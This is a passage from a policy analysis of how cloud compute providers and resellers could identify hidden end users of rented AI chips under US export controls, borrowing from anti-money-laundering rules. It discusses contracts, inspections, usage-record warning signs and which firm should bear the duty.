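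Besides the rules, FATF lists low profits, changes in banks' appetite for risk and conflicting regulations as reasons banks close accounts. A bank may blame compliance for closing an account that was unprofitable. FATF worries that customers who lose their banks move to unregulated services, where authorities see less of what they do.

Banks in the United States now also face pressure not to close customers' accounts. Federal prosecutors have reportedly subpoenaed banks for the names of people whose accounts they closed and the reasons, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed to focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, which could make keeping a difficult customer less risky for a bank.

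A neocloud has even less reason than a bank to keep risky customers. If the November rule makes it worry about resellers in Malaysia, it can stop selling through them and rent the same chips to an American start-up. The film studios and universities that bought from those resellers would have to find another supplier, perhaps one that checks its customers less carefully.

### How much criminal money the rules catch

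The best-known estimates suggest that authorities intercept little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of the money that criminals launder through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that member states confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost banks more than a hundred times what governments recover.

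Critics of these figures point out that nobody knows how much money criminals launder. The UN report estimated it at 2.7 percent of the world's economic output, with a range from 2.1 to 4 percent. With the same seizures, the share caught would be about 0.26 percent at the low end of the range and 0.14 percent at the high end. The rules would look successful by this measure only if the true total were a small fraction of the estimate.

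The better criticism is that seizures are the wrong measure. If a bank turns a launderer away, or the launderer never applies because the bank asks questions, nobody seizes anything. Police also use bank records to solve crimes without recovering the money. Pol's comparison includes the banks' costs but leaves out these benefits. The rules' defenders have not measured them either, so it is unclear whether the rules deter a lot of crime or very little.

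The same problem would affect a compute rule. If neoclouds reported closing 40 accounts in a year, an official could not tell whether they had caught most of the hidden developers or almost none. Sending the neoclouds invented customers, as the shell-company researchers did in their study, would test their checks more directly.

A low catch rate may also matter less for compute than for money laundering. A drug trafficker who loses 1 percent of the money keeps the rest, but a developer that loses its servers halfway through a training run is left with an unfinished model.

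### Where renting chips differs from moving money

Section 311 works because most of the world's large banks need dollar accounts in the United States. The chip market is at least as concentrated at the top, so neoclouds' need for new chips puts similar pressure on them. Chinese chips could weaken this pressure over time, just as Huione's own currency made it less dependent on banks.

A compute provider can also act after the service has begun. The New York bank cannot recall the café's $5,000 once Ana's bank has paid it out, so it has to catch a bad payment before then. If the neocloud identifies the developer on day 30 of a 100-day training run, it can still withhold 70 percent of the computing. The developer can save copies of the unfinished model and try to continue elsewhere, but must first find another 800 chips.

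Compute providers' clearest disadvantage compared with banks is that they have no standard message that carries the user's name. Payment messages already had a place for names when regulators began to demand more of them, because a bank cannot credit a payment unless the message identifies the recipient. Since a server can run without a company's name, providers would have to agree on a format for recording it, and someone would have to refuse orders that left the field blank.

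The user of rented compute can also change during the rental, whereas the sender of a payment is fixed once the payment has gone through. A reseller's servers can pass from a film studio to an AI developer overnight without a new order. The reseller would have to give the neocloud the name of each new user, or the neocloud would have to ask for it again every week or month.

Finally, a developer has more trouble than a launderer splitting its activity into small pieces. Danske's customers could spread their money over thousands of transfers that looked like ordinary trade, but a developer training a large model has to be a big customer of at least one supplier. A thief running a stolen model on a few servers can remain a small customer, which puts the thief closer to the launderer's position.

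### The invented chain under banking rules

The table shows how each banking rule would apply to the 800 chips in Malaysia, with the neocloud as the correspondent bank. In this scenario, the reseller follows the rule, and the front company lies if asked who the user is.

| Rule | What it would require | Last party the neocloud could name |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 13, ordinary account | Neocloud vets the reseller's owners, customer base and controls, and asks about unusual use | Reseller, or the front company if something prompts a question |
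| Recommendation 13, payable-through account | Neocloud must be able to identify whoever has direct access | Front company, though the neocloud would have to ask who logs in |
| Recommendation 17 | Neocloud cannot rely on an unregulated reseller, so it checks the reseller's customer itself | Front company |
| Recommendation 16 | Reseller sends its customer's name with the order | Front company |
| Section 311 | All providers close the accounts of a company that officials have named, and look for it among their customers' customers | Whichever company officials have already found |

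Applied to compute, most of the banking rules would let the neocloud identify one more party than it does today, the front company that rents from the reseller. They would not reach the developer behind the front company, because banking rules start the chain at the first institution that takes a customer's instructions. Here that institution is the reseller, which would treat the front company as its customer.

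Rule-makers could treat anyone who passes on computing power as a provider, so that the front company would have to send the developer's name up the chain with its order. The front company would presumably send a false name, but it would then be committing an offense itself, and its contract with the developer would be the evidence.

The payable-through standard gives the neocloud the best chance of finding the developer without the front company's help. To meet it, the neocloud would have to compare the people and network addresses that connect to its servers with the customer described in the reseller's file. If 30 engineers logged in every day and the file described a film studio with five employees, the neocloud could ask the reseller to explain the mismatch.

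Cutting off the front company would come too late if officials took as long as FinCEN took with Huione, where 196 days passed between the proposal and the ban. In that time, the 800 chips could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of their top speed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the developer could finish training a model with 70 billion parameters on nearly 13 trillion tokens before the ban. A compute version of section 311 would therefore need a way to suspend service while officials decide, and a quick appeal for companies suspended by mistake.

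## Detecting undeclared subletting through contracts, inspections and usage records

Suppose the reseller names the front company and describes it as a film studio, and the neocloud accepts the order. A week later, the developer's engineers log in. The neocloud can no longer refuse the rental, but it can still use its contract terms, inspections and the records from its own equipment to discover the developer and cut it off. It has a legal reason to keep looking, because BIS requires a license even if a restricted company starts using the chips long after delivery.

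### Contract terms

The neocloud can require the reseller to name each customer before handing over any servers, and to forbid those customers from passing the servers on. The second requirement is a flow-down clause, a term that makes a buyer impose duties on its own buyers. The neocloud can't ban subletting altogether, because the reseller's business is renting the servers to others.

If the ban covers only "subleasing", the front company could argue that it leases nothing to the developer and that the developer's engineers are contractors on a joint project. A tighter clause would require the customer to name every outside organization whose staff log in to the servers or whose models run on them. The clause would need an exception for occasional freelancers, because honest customers would soon stop reporting anyone if they had to report every freelancer.

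The neocloud can also ask for a signed end-use statement, which records who will use the chips and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that sellers of AI chips get certain information and commitments from their buyers in writing. A buyer that resells should give the next customer's name and address. A buyer that rents out computing power should attest that it does not let companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries train AI models on the chips. Every buyer should promise to follow US export rules and to pass them on to its own customers. A named person has to sign, and reluctance to do so may be a warning sign.

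BIS wrote these suggestions for exporters before it restricted remote access in November 2026. A neocloud could adapt them for its resellers. Morrison Foerster advises cloud providers to review their contracts in light of the new rule.

A statement made before delivery can go out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the agency never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have required some buyers to promise not to let companies from outside a short list of allied countries rent the chips to train the most advanced models. Each buyer would have signed once, however many shipments followed. The neocloud would do better to ask for a new statement every three months and whenever the order grows.

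Audit rights let the neocloud read the reseller's customer files, contracts and invoices. In the invented chain, these records correctly list the front company as the customer, and the audit would end there because the neocloud has no contract with the front company. To audit the front company, the neocloud would need the reseller to include the neocloud's audit rights in the front company's contract.

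The neocloud also needs a quick remedy, because a lawsuit for damages could take years and the developer may need the servers for only 100 days. A clause could let the neocloud stop adding servers as soon as it finds a discrepancy, and suspend the existing ones if the customer has not explained it within, say, three working days. That delay would give an honest customer, such as a film studio with a deadline, time to explain before losing its servers.

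### Europe's ban on re-export to Russia

The European Union has tried flow-down terms on a large scale. Since March 2024, EU companies that export certain sensitive goods, including many kinds of computer chips, have had to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts. Sales to a few partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and exporters must tell their national authorities about any breach they learn of.

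The European Commission also published a model clause on resellers. The buyer promises its "best efforts" to stop companies further down the chain from defeating the ban, and must set up a way of detecting such attempts. This is weaker than a promise that no goods will reach Russia, but a distributor could hardly guarantee what companies it doesn't know will do.

Western chips have continued to reach Russia through traders in third countries, and investigators have found them in Russian missiles and drones. This does not prove that buyers broke the clause, since those chips may have left Europe before 2024 or come from an American or Asian distributor that never signed it. But the clause has clearly not stopped this trade, because a trader can set up a company, sign whatever the supplier asks, resell the chips and close the company before anyone traces them.

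The same contract terms should work better for the neocloud than for a European chip exporter, provided that the neocloud uses its records to check compliance. An ordinary chip may cost a few dollars and change hands many times, and its maker has no further contact with it after the sale. The neocloud's servers stay on its own network, and it can switch them off.

### False end-use statements

US prosecutions show how much a supplier can learn by checking a signed statement. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for export to China. One defendant, who claimed to represent a company in Thailand, allegedly signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China.

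The seller did not cancel the order at that point, and in January 2024 it received more than $20 million in part payment. Then the same defendant asked the seller to include two other people in emails about an upcoming compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them had a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the list, which it called "odd". The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through.

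In this case, an email list and a failed attempt to verify the user were more informative than the certificate. The sale might have collapsed anyway, but the checks gave the seller good grounds to stop. Prosecutors can now cite the certificate as evidence of intent.

In April 2024, the same defendant allegedly approached the same seller for another 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai company and signed another statement. That order failed too. A supplier that searched its records only for the new company's name would have found nothing. Suppliers should also search for the names, telephone numbers and email addresses of the people who sign. The three defendants have not been convicted and are presumed innocent.

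### Dummy servers and inspections

Inspections can also fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a Southeast Asian company bought from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the group created false records naming the company as the end user, and a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. About $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

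The manufacturer audited the company that August, at least ten weeks later. Prosecutors allege that by then the defendants had filled the warehouse with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the servers. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for it, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

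One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The most senior defendant, a co-founder of the manufacturer Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers were diverted, but the allegations against the other two remain unproved.

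Switching the dummies on would have exposed them. If a customer should have 100 servers but has replaced 20 with dummies, an inspector who has ten started up at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. Reading the stickers on all 100 may reveal nothing wrong.

The alleged preparations also suggest that the group knew the inspection was coming. The date may have been hard to keep secret because two defendants worked for the manufacturer, one as a senior vice president and the other as a general manager in Taiwan. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), they reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two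 Super Micro employees, and some reports accuse the group of forging documents.

BIS's 2025 guidance recommends that suppliers visit data centers themselves or send independent certified auditors. Salespeople lose a commission when an inspection goes badly, so they should not choose the date or the inspector, and the inspector should report to someone outside the sales department.

The neocloud has little reason to worry about dummy servers, because a server that left the building would disappear from its network. In a hidden sublease, the front company lies about who is using the servers, so an inspector would learn more at its office than in the data center. The inspector could ask which employee gets the call when a server fails at night, and have that person log in and show that the studio's own staff are running the current job. A studio may object to showing an unreleased film, but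 it can show who controls the machines without revealing what is on them.

### What billing and network records can show

Between inspections, the neocloud can compare what the customer said with how the customer uses the service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al.) considers which records would be useful for this, based partly on interviews with six providers in late 2023 and early 2024. The providers generally did not look at customers' code or data, but they had billing records, network addresses and measurements of power and traffic, which they used to send invoices and fix faults.

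Some of these records are more reliable than others. Customers can falsify much of what they supply, such as names, addresses and device details, but they would struggle to falsify the number of chips they rented or the hours they used them, because the provider measures both. Power and traffic records fall in between, because a customer could alter them by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow the software down. A compliance officer should therefore start with the provider's own measurements and check whether the customer's claims match them.

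The table lists signs that a company other than the declared customer may be using the servers. Each has a common innocent explanation. If only the reseller sees a sign, the neocloud would need to use its audit rights to learn of it.

| Sign | Who can see it | Innocent explanation | What the officer could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different company pays the bill | Whoever sends the invoice, here the reseller for the front company | A parent company or investor pays | The funding agreement |
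| People log in from places where the customer has no office | Neocloud, from network addresses | Remote staff, business travel or a private network that hides locations | A list of staff locations |
| Many separate administrators, or all of them replaced at once | Operator of a managed cloud; with bare metal, perhaps the reseller | New hires or a new IT contractor | The contractor's name and contract |
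| Large, regular transfers to another company's network | Neocloud | Backups or purchased data | The owner of the destination and the reason |
| An order far too large for the firm | Reseller, or neocloud if it knows the firm | A start-up spending an investor's money | Confirmation from the investor |
| Servers working as several unconnected groups | Neocloud, from traffic between servers | Separate departments or projects | A list of projects and their managers |

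The landlord and the Singapore company can see almost none of these signs. If the landlord had provided the network connection, it might notice a change of carrier, but it would have no customer file to check the change against.

Two of the signs could expose the developer even if the front company were the established software firm with $200 million in revenue, which would pass every ownership and funding check. If the firm's own engineers had run its servers for two years and 30 new people then took over 800 chips in one weekend, the neocloud would have a reason to ask who they were. On bare-metal servers, it could not see the accounts, but it might see connections start to come from different networks. If the developer had been the only user from the start, the neocloud would have no earlier pattern to compare and could not detect the developer this way.

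The signs are also less independent than they look. A start-up with remote staff, paid for by an investor, would show three of them for one innocent reason. An officer who suspended every customer with three signs would suspend many legitimate start-ups.

BIS's 2025 guidance lists 11 warning signs for chip sellers, and a neocloud could use some of them to screen its customers. These include a home address on an order too big for one person, little online presence, a website whose English version differs suspiciously from the original-language version, and an address next to a company on a US restriction list. Any of these would be fairly unusual for a genuine customer renting hundreds of chips.

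Another sign on BIS's list is much weaker. The agency tells sellers to be wary of customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, or that bought far more afterward. Much of today's AI industry has grown up since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the sign would apply to most neoclouds and AI start-ups.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

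The neocloud could also ask the customer to declare its type of work and then check whether the servers' activity matches. Heim and co-authors expected large training runs to have a recognizable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, the servers exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to the outside world. Rendering a film looks different because each server can work on its own frames without exchanging data with the others.

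Software can learn to recognize such patterns. In one study that Heim and co-authors cite, researchers used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computer cluster to identify, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten AI model designs was running. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so results might be worse with real customers. Heim and co-authors also warn that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider reported each result to a regulator.

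This check could show that the supposed film studio is training a language model, but not who is training it. That finding would be a good reason to suspend the rental. If the front company had called itself an AI start-up, its declaration would match the pattern.

Heim and co-authors also looked at customers that split a training run among several providers. Each provider would see only part of the total, but it could still notice that the customer was using compute at a rate high enough for a large run. The provider could then ask whether the customer had accounts elsewhere, but it could not verify the answer unless providers shared records.

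More detailed monitoring reduces customers' privacy, because measurements of how a chip is working can reveal something about a customer's methods even if the provider doesn't see the customer's data. Heim and co-authors therefore wanted providers to say in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it. A customer may object to such measurements to protect trade secrets, so an objection is only weak evidence of a hidden user.

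### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose the neocloud grows to 1,000 tenants, ten of which secretly sublet. It buys software that flags 80 percent of the tenants that secretly sublet and 5 percent of honest tenants. The software catches eight of the ten, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 honest tenants (990 × 0.05 = 49.5), so only about one alert in seven is correct.

If the neocloud suspended all 58 flagged tenants, it would cut off about six honest tenants for each hidden sublease it caught and still miss two subleases. If it reported all 58 to BIS, officials would have to repeat the sorting. The neocloud should therefore question flagged tenants before suspending them.

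The neocloud can improve these odds by following each alert with a second check based on different evidence, such as contracts, staff lists and a call to the investor. If this check confirms 90 percent of the hidden subleases it examines and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the honest tenants, about seven true cases and five false ones remain. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which would not be true if the second check used the same login records.

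Alternatively, the neocloud can monitor fewer tenants. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 rent enough chips to pass BIS's threshold of 12 million total processing performance, and six of the ten hidden subleases are among them. The software then flags about five of those six and about two of the 34 honest tenants. Most alerts are now correct, but the neocloud does not monitor the four smaller subleases. An export official may accept that gap, but someone looking for a stolen model running on two servers would not.

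| | Software on all 1,000 tenants | Software on all tenants, then a documents check | Software on the 40 largest tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subleases found | 8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Honest tenants wrongly suspected | 49.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Hidden subleases missed | 2 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Share of suspicions that are right | 14% | 59% | 74% |

These results depend heavily on how common hidden subleases are, which nobody knows. If only one of the 1,000 tenants had a hidden sublease, the same software would still produce about 50 false alerts and, on average, fewer than one true alert. A neocloud could investigate every alert for a year, find nothing, and be unable to tell whether its software had missed a sublease or there were none to find.

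Alerts also create a legal problem. A supplier needs a license only if it knows of a restricted user or is aware of a high probability that there is one. A 14 percent chance is arguably not high, but a neocloud that ignored an alert could look as though it was avoiding the facts. Some companies might decide it is safer not to monitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security tries to prevent this by warning exporters that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement. A neocloud can best protect itself by keeping a short record of each alert, the question it asked and the answer it accepted.

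### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

A chip seller can also put pressure on cloud companies, because those companies will want more chips. In early November 2026, before BIS restricted remote access, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The limit covered only new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly told partners about it orally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

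Reports differ on what Nvidia wanted its partners to measure. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a revenue threshold. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) later described a refusal to supply customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

Whether a limit on Chinese customers' share of a neocloud's business is measured by chips or by revenue can determine whether the neocloud complies. Suppose it rents 6,000 older chips to non-Chinese customers at $2 an hour each and 4,000 newer ones to Chinese customers at $4. The Chinese customers have 40 percent of the chips but pay $16,000 of the neocloud's $28,000 hourly revenue, or 57 percent. The neocloud would meet a 50 percent limit based on chips but exceed one based on revenue. Without written terms, an auditor would not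 know which share to check, or whether a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

With a written definition, an auditor could check a revenue limit fairly well by comparing the neocloud's accounts with its invoices and bank receipts, and looking up where each paying customer has its headquarters. This would reveal a company that openly earned most of its money from Chinese customers, as some of Nvidia's partners may have done. The audit would also force the neocloud to list its customers by nationality, and an official could later ask for that list.

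However, the accounts show who pays for the chips, not who uses them. In the invented chain, the Chinese developer uses 80 percent of the neocloud's 1,000 chips, but the neocloud's accounts would list a Singapore reseller as the customer. If none of its other customers were Chinese, the neocloud could honestly report a Chinese share of zero. The Singapore company that bought the chips would also pass, because its only customer is the neocloud. A seller that applied the limit only to its direct buyers would never ask about the neocloud's customers.

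A neocloud could meet Nvidia's limit and still exceed BIS's. Under a 49 percent cap, one with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, which would put it at about 65 times BIS's 12 million threshold. A small neocloud that rented all of its 300 H100s to Chinese customers would break Nvidia's limit but stay well under BIS's.

After the BIS rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies, CNBC reported, citing two people. This condition avoids arguments over percentages, and one Chinese customer is enough to prove a breach. But compliance is harder to prove, because the neocloud has to be right about every user, including its resellers' customers. The condition also excludes customers that BIS's threshold would normally allow, such as a Chinese start-up that wants eight chips.

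The stricter condition may make some neoclouds more careful, but it may also encourage them to ask their resellers fewer questions, since one honest answer could lose them their chip supply. A seller could reduce that temptation by treating a neocloud more leniently if it finds and reports a hidden Chinese user itself than if an audit finds the user.

Prices give some idea of how strong the incentive to hide subletting might become. On November 9, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that black-market prices for a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million. After the BIS rule took effect, thousands of B300s went up for sale, many originally intended for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Stan reported that B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7 percent in a month. If chips become cheaper for everyone else while Chinese developers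 remain willing to pay a premium, an intermediary can earn more by renting servers at the ordinary price and subletting them to those developers.

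## Deciding which firm should carry the identification duty

A neocloud that questions its resellers and watches for hidden subletting has higher costs than a competitor that does neither. A law can remove the competitor's advantage by requiring both firms to make these checks. Lawmakers could put the duty to identify the end user on the chip seller, the company that owns or operates the chips, the firm that sells to the end user, every firm in the chain, or resellers that need a license to trade.

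Ideally, the firm with the duty can see who is using the chips and cut that user off. The firm has to face an enforceable legal penalty if it doesn't check, and a small company has to be able to afford the check. The arrangement should still work if someone in the chain lies.

### Which firm can prevent the harm most cheaply

Suppose a factory could prevent a fire with a $500 valve, while its neighbors could protect themselves only with $50,000 fireproof walls. If the factory has to pay for any fire damage, it will buy the valve. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in the factory's position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that it should bear the cost of accidents.

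In the hypothetical chain, the front company could identify the developer at the lowest cost, because it already knows the name and would only have to send an email. But the developer is paying it to keep quiet, and it can close before anyone fines it. Lawmakers therefore need to consider only firms that would check to avoid a penalty, and give the duty to the one that can do it at the lowest cost.

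Whoever assigns the duty should also compare firms by the cost per hidden user found, not the cost per check. Suppose one in 100 large orders hides a restricted user. The chip seller spends $1,000 per order on a few questions and finds 1 percent of the hidden users, at a cost of $10 million each. The neocloud spends $4,500 per order and finds half of them, at $900,000 each, so its check is better value even though it costs more per order.

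The $4,500 figure comes from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), which cited a survey of global banks whose customer reviews cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The Commerce Department had assumed $39 and 20 minutes. The cost hardly matters for a large rental, since even $4,500 adds only 0.03 percent to the $14 million cost of renting 800 chips for a year. The delay matters more, because a customer that needs servers for 100 days will not wait 210 days for them.

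### Liability for what a firm knew, and liability regardless

Liability under BIS's November rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a neocloud that asked sensible questions and was given convincing false answers has probably not broken the rule. Under strict liability, the neocloud would be liable however careful it had been. BIS used strict liability in its suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers sales to companies owned by listed firms.

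A knowledge standard is fair to firms that were deceived, but it can also reward firms for limiting what they learn. Regulators are trying to counter this. According to PYMNTS, they increasingly rely on the "high probability" test and look harder at poor due diligence. Pending legislation would give them ten years instead of five to bring a case and would reward whistleblowers, such as an engineer who notices who is really logging in.

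Under strict liability, a firm can't benefit from not knowing who its end users are, but it has a reason to turn away honest customers. Suppose a neocloud expects a $2 million profit on a reseller's $14 million order, and the penalty for serving a restricted user is $28 million. If officials always found out, the neocloud would lose money on average whenever the chance that the end user was restricted exceeded about 7 percent (2 ÷ 28). It would turn away a group of resellers even if nine in ten were honest. If officials found out only a quarter of the time, the cutoff would be about 29 percent.

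Raising a penalty beyond what a small firm can pay also adds little deterrence. A reseller with $500,000 in the bank cannot pay a $28 million fine, so that fine deters it little more than a $500,000 fine would.

A duty to carry out particular checks is a compromise between the two standards. The firm would be liable for failing to check, whatever it knew, but not for believing a convincing lie after checking properly. This seems to suit compute best, because it is much easier for an inspector to find out whether a neocloud asked for a name than what its managers suspected.

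The i2Coalition wanted the 2024 proposal to include "safe harbors", meaning clear steps that would protect a provider from penalties. Without them, it expected cautious companies to collect too much information and small ones to face constant legal uncertainty. But a front company can also read the steps and prepare its answers. Lawmakers could set a fixed minimum of required steps and also require firms to follow up on anything that contradicts what the customer told them.

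Firms may ignore even a clear duty if nobody enforces it. American banks ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, according to Egan and Heim. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks filed many more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

### The chip seller

The US government can easily regulate the chip seller, because American companies design the chips it wants to control. A duty on the seller would also impose no direct costs on resellers. But the seller asks its questions before the rental begins, and afterward it can only refuse to sell more chips.

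That threat is still useful against a dishonest neocloud if the seller is willing to lose a large customer. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China to ties between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and Alice Huang of Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes BIS's November rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. Official investigations have not publicly established that Megaspeed's chips went to China. Even so, a seller that earns billions from a buyer should not be the only one checking that buyer.

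According to Tan, Nvidia has argued for broad access to American compute because that access ties foreign developers to American technology. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to limit their Chinese business, which has left most of the checking to them.

### The chip owner or data center operator

A duty on the "owner" or "operator" could easily fall on the Singapore company or the landlord, neither of which can identify the users. A law should therefore define the operator as the company that controls access to the machines, which is the neocloud in the hypothetical chain.

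In 2023, Egan and Heim similarly proposed that compute providers carry the duty and also ask about subleasing where relevant. They expected low costs because only a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, offered enough chips to train the biggest models, and Microsoft had called for such checks. Their cost estimate does not fit a neocloud with 1,000 chips that rents most of them to one reseller.

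Other researchers and advocates want cloud companies to check customers' identities. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, advised BIS in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* to start with customer identification and work with providers to keep the cost down. FDD Action, a foreign policy advocacy group, lists know-your-customer checks by cloud providers among the steps needed to stop restricted companies from renting chips in its *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

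A law could give the neocloud a right to know the name of the reseller's customer and forbid it from handing over servers without that name. This would not help if the neocloud were lying. When officials suspect the operator, as in the Megaspeed investigations, they need records from the seller and the owner.

Industry groups warn that customers will move to foreign suppliers that require less information. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that foreign providers generally do not verify identity. BSA (2024), the software trade group, expected customers to go elsewhere if they had to wait for verification, and wanted providers to let them start in the meantime. If verification took 31 days, a hidden developer could finish almost a third of a 100-day training run before it ended. A provider could limit this by releasing only a few servers until it had verified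 the customer.

The warning about foreign suppliers was a strong objection to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The proposal applied to American companies, so a customer could have avoided the identity check by renting the same Nvidia chips from a European cloud. The warning is a weaker objection to the November rule, which applies to the chips themselves. A customer that leaves an American neocloud in Malaysia for a Malaysian one faces the same restriction if both use Nvidia chips.

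The customer could still choose a data center that uses Chinese chips. Tan warns that the cost of vetting users may push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, but adds that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export now. The objection will become stronger if they have more to export.

### The firm that sells to the end user

The i2Coalition opposed the 2024 proposal altogether, but it made a good case for starting with the reseller, which often already deals with the customer and collects the payment.

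Before the rental begins, the reseller can meet the customer's staff, read its accounts and ask how a company with $900,000 in revenue will pay $14 million. Once a bare-metal rental begins, the reseller may see very little of how the servers are used. It can cancel the contract, but may need the neocloud to shut down the servers. A Singapore reseller that owns no chips also has less to fear from US law than the neocloud does.

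A law that put the duty on "the firm that contracts with the end user" would put it on the front company that is hiding the user, and the reseller would have no duty. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every seller of computing power to find out whether its customer is the real user.

BSA suggested requiring customers to report large training runs, since providers often lack the information. An honest developer could file a more accurate report than any cloud company, but a developer trying to stay hidden would not file one. The requirement would therefore help officials who want an overview of frontier AI more than those looking for a concealed user.

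Managed platforms make it harder to tell who sells to the end user. A platform company might rent bare-metal servers, install its own software and let customers train models through a website. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate's version of the bill covers only infrastructure as a service. A restricted company could use a managed platform instead, so the institute recommends covering those too. The platform company would be a good choice to carry the identification duty, because it both deals with the customer and runs the software.

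### Every firm in the chain

Lawmakers could require every firm in the chain to identify its customer, and make each firm responsible for failures further down the chain. Suppose the reseller's check has a 50 percent chance of exposing the front company, and the neocloud's login monitoring has an independent 40 percent chance. Together they would have a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). If the developer's agent secretly owned the reseller, the reseller's check would be worthless, but the neocloud would still have a 40 percent chance of exposing the front company.

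However, each firm may do less if it expects the other to do the work. If the reseller's success rate fell to 30 percent and the neocloud's to 25, together they would expose the front company only about 48 percent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.75), slightly less often than a careful reseller working alone.

Giving the firms different jobs should reduce this problem. The reseller would identify the customer and find out who is paying. The neocloud would compare the reseller's file with the logins and shut down the servers if the two did not match. The Singapore company would only have to include these duties in its lease. Officials could punish each firm for neglecting its own job. The i2Coalition also asked for "more finely tuned divisions of responsibility" between firms.

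BSA objected to making providers responsible for judging their resellers, because a provider cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot tell whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort. This is a fair objection to punishing the neocloud for every mistake its reseller makes. It is much weaker if the neocloud has seen 30 engineers log in to the servers of a five-person film studio and has done nothing. The neocloud can also demand audit rights before it signs the contract.

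Honest resellers do not want to share their customer lists, which the i2Coalition called a "highly guarded, valuable asset". The law could bar the neocloud from using the names for sales, but resellers might not trust the neocloud to comply. An independent auditor could instead compare the reseller's customer files with the neocloud's login records and tell the neocloud only about mismatches. This would protect the names, but someone would have to pay the auditor.

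Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets companies find the names that appear on all their lists without revealing the others. Two neoclouds could use it to discover that each was renting 400 chips to the same front company. The method would not expose a developer that used a different front company for each order. Competitors would also need to ensure that US antitrust law allows them to share the information.

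### A license or register for resellers

A licensing agency could check who owns a reseller before the reseller sells anything, and might discover that the developer's agent controls it. Licensing would also make it an offense for the front company to pass on computing power without a license, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the company knew where the developer had its headquarters.

The shell-company experiment gives some support to this approach, because firms did best in several countries that licensed and inspected them. But Danske Bank was also licensed and still lied about its customers.

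Inspections may also come too late. An inspector who visits each reseller once a year on a random date has a 27 percent chance of arriving during a 100-day training run (100 ÷ 365).

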